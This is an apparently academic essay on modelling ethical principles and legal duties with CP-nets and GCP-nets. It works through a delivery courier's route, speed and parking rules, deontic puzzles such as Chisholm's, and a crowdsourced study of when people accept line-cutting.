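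Fuzzy constraints score an option by its worst violation, which suits safety-critical work. Greene and colleagues mention a preference for a treatment that deals reasonably well with all of a patient's problems over one that cures a single problem and ignores the rest. If a cure has the value 1, a partial improvement 0.6 and no treatment 0, the first treatment scores 0.6 and the second 0. The bottom of the table shows the method's weakness. A courier who has already passed the school at 50 scores 0.1 wherever the van stops, and so has no further reason to park legally.

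CP-nets need no numbers, so Loreggia and colleagues recommend them for ethical theories that rank actions without measuring them. The statements in a CP-net can also be conditional. Loreggia and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want to model what humans, or perhaps a majority of them, will consider ethical. Studies of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, have found that people's judgements vary with the circumstances, sometimes for no clear reason, even though one might think that ethical principles should hold regardless of context.

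They also count two of the limits described earlier as disadvantages for ethics. CP-nets can't represent every partial order, whereas soft constraints can, so a CP-net might only approximate the right ethical ordering. Comparing outcomes can also be slow, which may be unacceptable when a machine has to choose quickly between two catastrophic options. Soft constraints are nearly the opposite of acyclic CP-nets here, because they make it easy to compare two outcomes by working out their values, but finding the best outcome is hard in general. An acyclic CP-net is therefore probably better for a machine that has the freedom to look for the best plan, and soft constraints for one that must choose between two bad plans.

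### From a principle to the courier's priority network

The ethical part of the courier's network begins with a principle, something like "Don't expose children to danger that you could easily avoid." To turn this into cp-statements, the modeller has to decide which features it bears on and which value it favours for each. For the route, the result is

ring road ≻ school street.

This row relies on facts it doesn't include, such as that children use the school street and few people walk along the ring road, so it might be wrong during the summer holidays. A modeller could add a feature for whether school is open and make it a parent of Route, but the courier doesn't control that feature. A CP-net with complete tables would still need to rank its two values, as if one were better than the other. The practical solution is to fix the value of such a feature before looking for the best outcome.

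On the school street, the same principle favours 30, the legal limit, over 50. On the ring road, the principle doesn't clearly favour either speed, and the row that ranks 50 above 30 comes from consideration for other drivers.

With parking held fixed, these rows allow four worsening flips. The Route table gives ring road at 50 → school street at 50, and ring road at 30 → school street at 30. The Speed table gives ring road at 50 → ring road at 30, and school street at 30 → school street at 50. Three of these flips form the line shown earlier: ring road at 50 → ring road at 30 → school street at 30 → school street at 50.

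The line also ranks two pairs that no single flip connects. One is the ring road at 50 over the school street at 30. Most people who care about children's safety would agree with this ranking, but the network derives it through the ring road at 30, so it depends on the row about other drivers. If the modeller leaves that row blank, the network can't compare these two combinations. It also can't compare them if the modeller decides that 30 is better than 50 on both roads, because the four combinations form a line only when the better speed on one road is the worse speed on the other.

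Adding the choice of parking gives two copies of the ranking of the four ways of driving, one for the bay and one for the bus lane at the door. Each copy ranks 6 pairs, which makes 12. Each way of driving is better with the bay than with the bus lane, which adds 4. In another 6 pairs, one option has both better driving and better parking. The network therefore ranks 22 pairs. In the 6 pairs it leaves unranked, the better driver parks in the bus lane and the other parks in the bay.

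### Is an ethical principle a kind of ranking?

The approach depends on the premise that ethical principles, like preferences, are priority orderings over possible decisions. Greene and colleagues left this question open. They observed that values often come in degrees and so resemble preferences, but wondered whether values might need "something completely different".

Prohibitions are hard to write as a network. Rossi gives the example of a robot butler that should prepare dinner but not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. Ranking the cat last in the main-course table, below fish and meat, doesn't forbid cooking it. If the house has neither fish nor meat, the cat is the best main course available, and the usual sweep through the network will select it.

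A CP-net doesn't mark which outcomes are acceptable. Loreggia and colleagues describe how to translate one into hard constraints by requiring the top value of each row whenever the row's condition holds. The outcomes that satisfy all these constraints are the network's undominated outcomes. For the courier's priorities, the constraints require the ring road, the legal bay, 50 on the ring road and 30 on the school street. Only one outcome satisfies them all, so by the definition given earlier it is obligatory and the other seven are impermissible, including a slow drive past the school followed by legal parking. A ranking can be treated as forbidding every outcome except the best, or as forbidding none, but it doesn't show where to set a cutoff between these extremes.

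Adding hard constraints alongside the network can fix this. Greene and colleagues wanted hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws", and prioritised, context-dependent ones for the rest of common-sense morality. They also wanted to limit the probability of breaking a law, since an agent is often unsure of the consequences of its actions. If they are right, CP-nets can represent only part of ethics.

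A consequentialist, who judges actions by their total effects, will object that all-else-equal statements provide no way to add up harms across features. With n independent yes/no considerations, a CP-net ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs of outcomes, which is 19 of the 28 pairs for three considerations but only about 11% of pairs for ten. An action that does badly on nine of the ten is incomparable with one that does badly only on the tenth. The two medical treatments are also incomparable if each is described by how well it deals with each problem and more treatment is always better. One treatment is better for one problem and the other for the rest, and the cp-statements provide no way to weigh these advantages against each other.

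Other moral orderings can't be written as a CP-net even when every comparison is clear. Suppose a charity can send a large or a small parcel to each of two families. It thinks two large parcels are best, two small ones are next best, and unequal parcels are worst. The preferred size of each family's parcel is then whatever size the other family gets, so each feature is a parent of the other. The resulting network ranks equal treatment above unequal treatment, but leaves two large parcels incomparable with two small ones. These outcomes differ in both features, and changing one parcel at a time first produces an unequal distribution, which ranks below both. The charity's view of fairness is fairly ordinary, but a CP-net over these two features can't express it. A single feature with four values could, but its table would just list the whole ranking.

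### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete and correct ranking doesn't contain the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticizes the common practice of aligning AI systems with human preferences. They call preference a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another, whereas values such as honesty and health are thick concepts, which also describe the option. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and without knowing these it is hard to predict how a ranking should extend to new cases. If the city opens a third road past a nursing home, the Route table will have no entry for it, but a courier who understands why the school street is a bad choice will probably avoid the new road too.

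Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. First, separate procedures evaluate the options, one for each value. Another procedure then ranks the options by weighing these evaluations against each other, leaving gaps where it can't. Finally, the person uses the ranking to choose. On this model, the courier would assess danger to children and inconvenience to other drivers separately, and a priority network would record only how the two assessments were weighed. They recommend CP-nets for recording incomplete preferences, because the gaps make hard choices visible, but they object to treating the ranking as basic.

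They also argue that judgements about norms differ from ordinary preferences. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they ask annotators, for example, which of two answers is less harmful. The developers call these choices preferences, but the annotators are applying a standard of harmlessness, and their choices are evidence about what it requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This shows what users would enjoy but doesn't make the copying acceptable. If we asked people to fill in the courier's priority network, their answers would also be evidence about the norms, and could be wrong.

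This criticism applies less to the work on CP-nets than to much of AI alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, writes that most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the assumption that acting in line with human preferences means acting in line with human values. The CP-net researchers don't assume this. They represent preferences and values in separate networks, and according to *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), principles should override the decision maker's preferences when they conflict. Part of the criticism still applies, because a network of norms records how the norms rank options but not the norms themselves.

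### How far the proponents' replies go

Proponents of CP-nets point out that anyone can read the statements. Loreggia and colleagues contrast this with a system trained on examples of dilemmas and their solutions, which might be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another and would inherit any bias in the examples. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* gives a similar reason for choosing CP-nets, that they are "graphical and intuitive". This partly answers the objection about reasons. A machine that rejects the school street can cite the row that ranks it lower, and a person who disagrees knows which row to dispute. But the network contains no justification for the row, so anyone who wants one has to ask the modeller.

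The second reply is that CP-nets don't need numbers. Loreggia and colleagues note that numbers can be cumbersome even for everyday preferences, and think this argument may be stronger for ethics. It is a good reason to prefer CP-nets to weighted constraints if one doubts that the courier's 4 and 10 points measure anything. But it doesn't help with adding up harms, because they can't be added without numbers. A utilitarian will see the six unranked pairs as missing information, while someone who thinks that some values can't be weighed against each other may see them as accurate.

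Context-dependent preferences make rules less rigid, but only in contexts the modeller has foreseen. Greene and colleagues point out that applying a rule strictly can produce an unacceptable result, and that the rules may not cover a case at all. Aristotle thought that a good judge therefore needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law by independent judgement. A modeller who thinks of urgent medicine can add a conditional row that makes the school street better for parcels containing it. Without that row, the medicine will go by the ring road. Later work on when people think a rule may be broken tries to model some of this independent judgement.

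None of these replies helps with absolute prohibitions or with the charity's view of fairness. Those need hard constraints or a more expressive language, and Rossi and Mattei ask whether the approach could be generalised to more expressive logics. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, discuss machines that combine data-driven and logical reasoning, so at least some proponents are not committed to a single technique. It is still reasonable to think that duties and rankings are related, since, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, logicians have reformulated deontic logic, the logic of duties, in terms of preference logic. The claim that duties and rankings have the same structure is too strong, but many ethical considerations rank options, and a CP-net seems a reasonable format for those.

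### Who decides the priorities

Someone has to fill in a network's tables. Rossi and Mattei discuss who should do this under the heading "Who Decides the Ethical Boundary?" but offer mostly questions. They ask whether human values are suitable for machines, which have abilities that people lack but don't feel the guilt or empathy that supports human ethical behaviour. They also note that what is ethical in one culture may not be in another, and that principles change, so somebody has to keep a deployed system up to date. They want the people affected to have a voice, along with consumer associations, civil society groups and policy makers.

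Modelling what a majority considers ethical, as Loreggia and colleagues suggest, would be simpler to carry out but risky. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving the people most affected more weight, or in some cases a veto. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central challenge for theorists is not to identify the "true" moral principles for AI. In the same spirit, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all consequences. Where people can't agree, a system might follow the norms they would have agreed on, though someone would still have to work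 out what those are.

CP-nets may suit such negotiations, since people can discuss one short statement at a time, but a small change can have surprising effects. Suppose the ring road runs past a block of flats, and the residents persuade the others that fumes and noise make it the worse route. Everyone still agrees on both rows about speed. With only the Route row reversed, the line becomes

school street at 30 → school street at 50 → ring road at 50 → ring road at 30.

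Driving past the school at 50 was the worst of the four and is now second best, above any use of the ring road. The residents did not ask for this, and they would notice it only if someone showed them the ranking of whole deliveries before they agreed to the row.

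## Writing legal duties, exceptions and permissions as a network

The courier's speed limit and parking rule come from the law, and legislators seldom write laws as rankings. Laws usually state what people must do, what they may do, and sometimes what they must do after breaking another rule. Deontic logic is the study of how such duties and permissions follow from one another. In its notation, Oφ means "φ is obligatory" and Pφ means "φ is permitted", where φ might be "the van takes the ring road". In the best-known version, standard deontic logic, some possible situations, or *worlds*, are ideal, meaning that everything in them is as it should be. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and permitted if it is true in at least one.

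This division into ideal and other worlds has some strange consequences. The legal theorist Alf Ross pointed out that a duty to post a letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it, because "someone posts or burns the letter" is true in every world where someone posts it. A more serious problem is that we can't use the ideal worlds to work out what people should do once they have broken a rule. If vans must avoid the school street, no ideal world has a van there, so none of them shows how fast a van on that street should go.

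### Duties as comparisons

*A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020) replaces the ideal worlds with a ranking of all worlds. A duty here means that compliance is better than violation, all else equal. More exactly, the duty Oφ holds if, whenever two worlds disagree about φ but agree on every basic statement that φ doesn't mention, the world where φ is true is better. The permission Pφ requires only that this world be at least as good. The conditional duty O(ψ|φ), which puts the condition first, means "under condition ψ, φ is obligatory". It is defined like Oφ, but compares only worlds where ψ holds.

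The all-else-equal comparison comes from von Wright, who noticed that a person's preference between two states of affairs usually depends on the circumstances. He counted only the circumstances the person takes into account at the time, the "preference horizon". The courier's horizon consists of route, speed and parking. A duty to park legally therefore ranks the bay above the door in four pairs of outcomes, one for each combination of route and speed. The cp-statement bay ≻ door gives the same four rankings.

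*Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022), the longer version of the paper, proves several properties of these duties. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Duties about different features can be combined, so a courier who must take the ring road and must use a bay has a duty to do both. Ross's inference, from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post or burn it, fails. Suppose the options, from best to worst, are just posting the letter, doing nothing, both posting and burning it, and just burning it. Posting is better than not posting whether or not the letter is burned, so it is obligatory. But just burning the letter is worse than doing nothing, so there is no duty to post or burn it.

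One drawback is that two logically equivalent duties can have different force, because "all else" means everything the wording leaves out. "Park legally" compares only outcomes with the radio in the same state. "Park legally with the radio on or off" mentions the radio, so it also ranks legal parking with the radio on above illegal parking with the radio off. Loreggia and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by holding fixed every statement that doesn't affect whether φ is true.

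### From rules to tables

A network can represent only part of this logic. In *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) restrict each rule to one value of one feature, under a condition that fixes the values of other features. A rule is either an obligation or a *liberty*, which permits both an action and its omission. They leave out one-sided permissions because they assume that anything permitted is either obligatory or a liberty.

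Each basic statement in a set of rules becomes a feature with two values, and every feature in a rule's condition becomes a parent of the feature the rule is about. In that feature's preference table, an obligation adds a row that ranks compliance above violation, and a liberty adds a row with a tie, written ≈. If no rule covers a case, its row stays blank.

| Rule | Type | Row in the network |
|---|---|---|
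| Avoid the school street | obligation | ring road ≻ school street |
| On the school street, drive at 30 | obligation | on the school street: 30 ≻ 50 |
| Use a legal bay | obligation | bay ≻ door |
| On the ring road, drive at either speed | liberty | on the ring road: 50 ≈ 30 |
| (no rule about speed on the ring road) | none | on the ring road: blank |

The translation needs GCP-nets because of the blank row. It uses the definition by Goldsmith and colleagues, which also allows a table to rank the same two values both ways. However, the rules in that definition are all strict. Writing the liberty as two opposite strict rules would make the ring road at 50 better than itself, since one flip would lead to 30 and another back to 50. The 2022 paper therefore adds ties to GCP-nets. An earlier version, *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, took the ties from an existing extension called CP-nets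 with indifference.

The main theorem of the GCP-net paper is that the network induces the smallest order that satisfies the rules, meaning the order contains every comparison the rules require and no others. The theorem needs a small repair to its definition of duty. Loreggia and colleagues keep the definition from the earlier logic, where any two worlds are comparable, and it only rules out a violation that is at least as good as compliance. When worlds can be incomparable, a ranking that leaves every pair unranked meets this condition, and it would be the smallest. The proof assumes that compliance is strictly better than violation, and the theorem holds for consistent rules if duty is defined that way.

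### Duties that apply after a breach

van der Torre and Tan define contrary-to-duty obligations as duties that are in force only if someone has violated another duty. They are common in law. Loreggia and colleagues mention contracts that require a late supplier to inform the customer, replace defective goods or pay a penalty, and liability rules that require people to repair the harm they have caused.

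The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about such duties in 1963. The courier's priority network has the same structure as his example:

1. The van must take the ring road.
2. If it takes the ring road, it must go at 50.
3. If it takes the school street, it must go at 30.
4. It takes the school street.

Nothing seems wrong with these statements, and a courier could easily be in this position. In standard deontic logic, one natural translation of the second statement is O(ring road → 50), which together with the first implies O(50). If we translate the third as "school street → O(30)", it and the fourth imply O(30). The van would then have to go at both speeds in every ideal world, which is impossible.

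Writing the third statement as O(school street → 30), with the duty outside the conditional, removes the contradiction. But the van is not on the school street in any ideal world, so this version already follows from the first statement, and so does O(school street → 50). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same two failures in many deontic systems, where the sentences either contradict each other or are no longer independent.

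A ranking can have more than two levels, so it can place a breach followed by the right response between full compliance and a double breach. The first three statements are the Route row and the two Speed rows of the priority network. In that network, taking the school street at 30 ranks below taking the ring road at either speed, but above taking the school street at 50.

Loreggia and colleagues prove that a network with rules of this form is always consistent. The fourth statement is a fact about what the courier does, so it has no row. To apply it, we fix Route at the school street and read off 30. Logicians call this step *factual detachment*. It combines a conditional duty with a fact to derive a duty for the specific case.

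The contradiction also needed *deontic detachment*, the step from "you must take the ring road" and "if you take it, you must go at 50" to "you must go at 50". The network avoids the contradiction because it doesn't support this step. An unconditional duty to go at 50 would mean deleting the arrow from Route to Speed. Losing the step is a modest drawback. If vans had to pay a toll before using the ring road, the best outcome would still include paying it, but the network would contain no duty to pay that applied to a courier heading for the school street.

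A puzzle by the philosopher James Forrester shows a weakness in the all-else-equal reading. Its premises are that you must not kill, that if you kill, you must kill gently, and that killing gently is a way of killing. Loreggia and colleagues show that these premises are consistent by giving a ranking of three worlds that satisfies them all. Killing violently ranks last, and killing gently ties with not killing. The tie is possible because the ban on killing applies only when comparing worlds that differ only in whether you kill, and a gentle killing also differs from no killing in gentleness.

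### When the law is silent

The same thing can happen in the courier example. A traffic code might well have no rule favouring 50 on the ring road. If that row is blank, taking the ring road at 50 breaks no duty, while taking the school street at 30 breaks the duty to avoid that street. Any lawyer would say that the first is better, but the network leaves them incomparable. The only worsening flip in driving from the ring road at 50 is to the school street at 50. That is already the worst of the four options, so no worsening flip leads from there to the school street at 30.

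An explicit liberty restores the comparison between the ring road at 50 and the school street at 30. If 50 and 30 are tied on the ring road, the ring road at 50 is as good as the ring road at 30, which is better than the school street at 30. The table shows the effect on all 28 pairs of deliveries, including parking.

| Ring-road speed | Order of the four ways of driving | Ranked | Tied | Incomparable |
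|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ≻ 30 | ring 50 → ring 30 → school 30 → school 50 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| blank | ring 30 → school 30 → school 50, and ring 50 → school 50 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| 50 ≈ 30 | ring 50 ≈ ring 30 → school 30 → school 50 | 21 | 2 | 5 |

The blank row also has the odd side effect that the ring road at 30 ranks above the school street at 30 but the ring road at 50 doesn't, although neither speed is legally preferred to the other.

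Loreggia and colleagues meet this problem in their own example, a fictional town called Cattown. Its mayor forbids dogs, lets people choose whether to keep cats, requires a fence where there is a dog and forbids one where there isn't, and requires fences to be white. No rule covers colour when there is no fence. Fence colour therefore works like speed in the courier's case, where "no fence" corresponds to the ring road, "fence" to the school street and white to 30. They notice that, for a house without a dog, the rules don't settle whether having no fence, whatever the colour, is better than having a white one. They solve this by adding a liberty to choose any colour when there is no fence, which corresponds to the courier's tie.

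They regard this kind of gap as easy to fix. It is in Cattown, where a fence that doesn't exist has no colour, so adding a tie commits nobody to anything. But a van on the ring road does travel at 50 or 30, so adding a tie there would record a permission that the legislature never gave.

The gap matters because most contrary-to-duty obligations concern only what happens after a breach, so most will leave it. For example, "deliver on time" and "if you are late, notify the customer" leave open whether to notify a customer whose parcel is on time. A network of these two rules therefore can't rank an on-time delivery without a notice above a late one with a notice.

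In their 2020 logic, Loreggia and colleagues avoid the gap by turning every conditional duty into two rows, the second of which reverses the ranking when the condition is false. The duty to drive at 30 on the school street would automatically produce a preference for 50 on the ring road. In their example, Mary had already enacted both halves of the fence rule, so the extra row made no difference. In the delivery contract, though, the extra row would make notifying a customer whose parcel is on time worse than not notifying them. Neither the contract nor their definition of conditional duty supports that ranking. The GCP-net translation is an improvement here, even though it brings back the gap.

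Another approach would be to rank outcomes directly by the duties they break. Loreggia and colleagues quote the logician David Makinson, who called a ranking based on the set of violated rules "perfectly precise". One outcome is better than another if it breaks only some of the rules that the other breaks. The courier's ring road at 50 breaks none, so it ranks above the school street at 30 without any rule about ring-road speed. For all eight deliveries, this method gives the order in the last row of the table, including the two ties. Their abstract describes the aim similarly, as preferring states where people respect more of the rules, but a network with blank rows doesn't always achieve it.

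A modeller who wants to leave options unranked where the law doesn't rank them could instead use Wilson's conditional preference theories to state that the ring road is better than the school street *whatever the speed*. Both ring-road options would then rank above both school-street options, while 50 and 30 on the ring road would remain incomparable. This seems to me the most faithful version of the courier's traffic code, but it is not a GCP-net.

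### Permission granted and permission by default

Lawyers distinguish between explicit permission (*strong permission*) and the mere absence of a prohibition (*weak permission*). For example, an express right to drive at 50 might stop a local authority from banning it, whereas the authority would be free to do so if the law were silent. *Obligation, free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* traces this usual sense of strong permission to von Wright's work of 1963.

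An action is usually called strongly permitted if the rules imply a permission, and weakly permitted if they don't imply a prohibition. Loreggia and colleagues express this distinction in the ranking instead. In Cattown, the rules grant an express liberty to have a cat, so having one and not having one are tied. No rule mentions bobcats, so the bobcat feature has an empty table and its two values are incomparable. John thinks he may therefore keep a bobcat, while Mary thinks he should have asked. The network records the absence of a rule but doesn't settle whether that absence is enough to permit keeping one.

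The 2020 logic can't make this distinction, because any two worlds are comparable and anything no rule mentions becomes a tie. The tables in the GCP-net paper do make it, but the paper's formal definition of permission again needs repair. It requires only that refraining from an action is never strictly better than doing it. Incomparable outcomes also meet that requirement, so the definition, read literally, gives John his liberty.

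Using incomparability to represent what the law doesn't regulate loses many comparisons. A blameless house with a bobcat is incomparable with a house that has an unfenced dog and no bobcat. Similarly, if the modeller adds the van's radio to the courier's original priority network, with an empty table because the law doesn't regulate it, the best delivery with the radio on becomes incomparable with the worst delivery with the radio off. The network then ranks only 44 of the 120 pairs among the 16 outcomes. If the table instead made radio on and radio off equal, the network would rank 88 pairs and treat 8 as equal.

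Loreggia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomparability. Outcomes are *strongly incomparable* if no series of flips connects them, even ignoring the direction of the flips, as with houses with and without bobcats. They are *weakly incomparable* if flips connect them but no chain runs in a single direction. Loreggia and colleagues attribute the strong kind to missing information and the weak kind to missing dependencies between features, which are easier to supply. The courier's blank row doesn't fit this explanation. The ring road at 50 and at 30 are connected through the school street, so they count as weakly incomparable, although the cause is a missing rule. The definitions reveal a missing rule only when no rule covers the feature in any circumstances. Finding a rule that is missing only in some circumstances requires checking the tables for blanks.

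Treating a liberty as a tie causes more trouble when other duties depend on it. Suppose Cattown adds a rule that cats must wear collars. The liberty to keep a cat makes the two choices equal, all else equal, so

no cat, collar ≈ cat, collar ≻ cat, no collar ≈ no cat, no collar.

People without cats would do better to own a collar. If the town tries to prevent this by expressly letting people without cats choose whether to own a collar, the first and last of these outcomes are tied as well, and the rules contradict each other. This is the careless tie described earlier. It is hard to avoid here because many laws let people choose whether to do something and then regulate how they do it. For example, people may choose whether to drive, but drivers need a licence.

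The collar case can be solved by applying the liberty only if there is a collar and making it better to have no cat if there isn't one. The three lawful outcomes are then tied, and a cat without a collar is worse. But whether to have a cat now depends on the collar, and the collar depends on the cat, so the graph contains a cycle.

In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) study weak and strong permission in input/output logic, which derives duties and permissions from rules rather than from a ranking of worlds. This logic doesn't have to represent the law's silence as a tie or a gap in an order. It is probably a better tool for someone who wants to know only what the law permits, but it doesn't by itself supply the ranking we need for a comparison with the courier's preferences.

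### Exceptions and conflicting rules

An exception suspends a duty in certain circumstances. Suppose vans may stop in the bus lane before 8 a.m. We can add Time as a parent of Parking, with bay ≻ door after 8 and bay ≈ door before. The table for Time can stay empty, which is an advantage of GCP-nets over complete CP-nets. The resulting incomparability doesn't matter here, because the courier doesn't choose the time of day.

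In the tables, an exception looks much like a contrary-to-duty obligation because both are conditional rows, but only the obligation has a parent value that is itself a breach. Stopping at the door before 8 breaks no rule, whereas driving at 30 past the school follows a breach, as the Route table shows by ranking the school street lower. Both differ from a justified breach, where the rule still applies but people think it is acceptable to break it.

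The modeller must also limit the general rule, "use the bay", to deliveries after 8. If the network contains that rule with no condition alongside "before 8, use either", then for an early delivery the bay is both better than the door and equal to it. Lawyers let the specific rule override the general one, but the translation treats all rules alike, so the modeller has to rewrite the general rule for every further exception. An exception that lets vans with urgent medicine use either road would be harder still, because the proper speed depends on the road and the tie would cause the same problem as in the cats and collars example.

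Some conflicts between legal rules have no agreed answer. If one regulation requires 30 past the school and another requires vans with donor organs to go at 50, a courier carrying a kidney has both 30 ≻ 50 and 50 ≻ 30 in the same row. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that such a row always makes the whole network inconsistent. The inconsistency shows that the rules conflict, but the network cannot record that one authority outranks the other. *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, by van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, studies how an ordering of states as better or worse corresponds to a priority ordering of the properties in a law. A network of legal rules lacks something like this priority ordering.

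The rules also need interpreting before anyone can translate them. A bay reserved for "loading" may or may not be open to a courier who hands over one envelope, and a duty to drive "with due care" near a school doesn't specify a speed. Every feature in the network needs a definite value, so someone must decide in advance what such words mean, including in cases that the legislature left to the courts.

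### Checking a network of rules

Direct conflicts are fairly easy to find by comparing rules in pairs when each condition is just a list of feature values. Two obligations about the same feature conflict if they favour opposite values and their conditions can hold together. Gaps are harder to find. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether a GCP-net has neither gaps nor direct conflicts is coNP-complete. A single uncovered case quickly proves that a gap exists, but nobody knows a polynomial method that can always prove there are none. Their argument also applies when conditions are simple lists of values, and the difficulty then comes from finding the gaps. This is a problem for legal rules because the ranking of a blameless delivery can depend on an unnoticed gap.

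If a network has ties or cycles, a longer series of flips may lead back to its starting point even when no two rules conflict directly. This can't happen in an acyclic network with only strict and blank rows, because filling in the blanks in any way gives an ordinary acyclic CP-net, which is always consistent.

Laws can easily produce cycles. In another Cattown example, Loreggia and colleagues consider a rule that a dog must be behind a fence or on a leash. Their language has no "or", so they use two conditional duties: a dog without a fence must have a leash, and a dog without a leash must have a fence. Fence and Leash are then each other's parents. The network is still consistent, since every worsening flip removes a dog's sole safeguard. But no rule covers a dog with both safeguards, so having both is incomparable with having neither. Loreggia and colleagues suggest adding permissions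 to have both, if that is what the rule means. Expressed as liberties, these permissions make the three safe arrangements equal and rank them above the unsafe one.

A network with cycles therefore needs checking. Loreggia and colleagues write that consistency and dominance can be NP-complete, which understates the PSPACE result described earlier. Their longer paper on the logic reports a polynomial-time test for whether a set of duties and permissions can all hold at once, but only for a fixed number of basic statements, so it doesn't show how running time grows as a legal code covers more features. A full traffic code would have far too many outcomes for a computer to list all the flips and look for a loop, so its drafters would have to keep the graph acyclic where they could and test the remaining cycles in small groups.

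## Modelling when people think a rule may be broken

Someone drafting a traffic code can add an exception to the table for Parking only if they have thought of it. People also recognise acceptable breaches that nobody listed in advance. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* gives the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. A wheelchair user would enter without hesitation, and nobody would stop an ambulance. Such a judgment concerns whether the breach is wrong at all, unlike a contrary-to-duty obligation. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Loreggia, Mattei and Rossi, studied these judgments using the familiar rule "no cutting in line", and extended CP-nets to model people's answers.

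### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

In 2020, Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They randomly assigned each participant to imagine standing in line at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security. Participants then read about people who wanted to skip the line. The cases differed in how long the person would hold up the line, how much that person would gain, whether the people waiting would gain too, and how likely the situation was. Participants answered yes or no to questions such as whether a customer who had dropped his soup spoon could ask for a new one without waiting.

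The participants also rated each request on seven scales. Five covered how much better or worse off the request would leave the whole line, the first person in it, someone in the middle, the last person and the person cutting in. The other two covered what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in and how likely the situation was on a given day. The likelihood scale ran from 0 to 100 and the others from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). Half the participants gave their ratings before their yes-or-no answers and half afterwards.

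The table shows how many people thought each request was OK.

| Deli | Bathroom | Airport security |
|---|---|---|
| diabetic urgently needs sugar: 89% | about to vomit: 86% | flight leaves in 20 minutes: 59% |
| technician has come to repair the oven: 88% | helps an elderly person at the front: 85% | has to leave the line for the bathroom: 57% |
| used the last of the soap: 88% | may have left a jacket inside: 80% | has a loudly crying baby: 56% |
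| dropped a spoon: 85% | has come to clean: 78% | left a jacket at check-in: 50% |
| bathroom has no toilet paper: 81% | only needs to wash hands: 46% | works at a café inside: 45% |
| father is already ordering: 72% | has a friend at the front: 27% | flight leaves in 3 hours: 19% |
| spouse is already ordering: 69% | needs the toilet: 25% | |
| wants more tap water: 56% | | |
| has fasted for 24 hours: 31% | | |
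| has questions about a catering order: 31% | | |
| wants another soda: 31% | | |
| wants a sandwich: 21% | | |

These percentages combine the article's separate figures for the two question orders. The article reports that 301 people remained after an attention check, but its fractions fit about 400 respondents. Its text also codes "OK" as 1, which would mean that four in five people let a stranger cut in line to order a sandwich. The table uses the opposite coding, which matches the article's chart.

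The same people judged all the deli requests, so at least two thirds of them allowed the diabetic and refused the sandwich. Few can have been applying a flat ban. Perhaps they followed a subtler rule, that people must wait only if they want what the line is for, such as a purchase or a turn in the toilet. Awad and colleagues coded every request for this, though they note that the "main service" of a line is open to interpretation. The rule fits the judgments about the spoon and the soap but not those about the diabetic, who wants to buy food. Applied to the percentages above, it matches about 56% of individual answers, slightly worse than always guessing "OK".

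### What predicted the answers

Of the seven ratings, the one about everyone cutting in correlated most strongly with the yes-or-no answers. People who expected more harm if everyone did the same were less likely to allow the request. For each reason, Awad and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by their rating on a scale and compared the groups' answers in pairs, making 150 comparisons per scale. In their appendix, 62 of these are statistically significant for the question about everyone cutting in, and 17 for the benefit to the person cutting in. Chance alone would produce seven or eight per scale. Awad and colleagues concluded that participants were generally thinking only of the harm to others, and left the cutter's benefit out of their model of the final judgment.

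This conclusion is too strong. Each comparison covers a single reason, so the comparisons show only that people who rated the diabetic's gain unusually high were no more likely than others to let the diabetic go first. Need seems to matter a great deal when different reasons are compared. The diabetic and the sandwich customer both want to order food and would presumably hold up the line for about as long, yet 89% of people allowed the diabetic to cut and only 21% allowed the sandwich customer. Ratings of the cutter's benefit also differed significantly between the diabetic and every other deli request. Ten of the 17 significant results came from the airport, which supplied only six of the 25 reasons, so the benefit may matter there even among people judging the same reason.

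To test the effect of location, the researchers picked four reasons from each setting and compared the average answers. Answers for the airport differed sharply from those for the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ from each other. But the reasons weren't the same in each place, so they may explain part of the difference. The closest match between settings is the forgotten jacket. About 80% would let someone look for it in the bathroom, while 50% would let someone who had left it at check-in skip the security line.

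### From CP-nets to SEP-nets

Awad and colleagues first try to describe such judgments with an ordinary network. In their example, John is at the front of a line. He never lets anyone cut in at the airport, but elsewhere he lets people cut in if he is on time and refuses if he is late. His network has features for the place, his punctuality and his answer, with arrows from the first two to the third. John doesn't choose the place, so the researchers leave its table blank, as a GCP-net allows. The induced order then splits into two separate parts, one for the airport and one for everywhere else.

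Blank tables solve the problem of context, but the network still can't represent what John thinks about before answering. He might estimate how long the people in line will wait, or what would happen if everyone asked. He calculates these numbers rather than choosing or ranking them. A modeller could skip them and give the judgment one row for each of the 25 reasons, but the result would list verdicts without explaining them.

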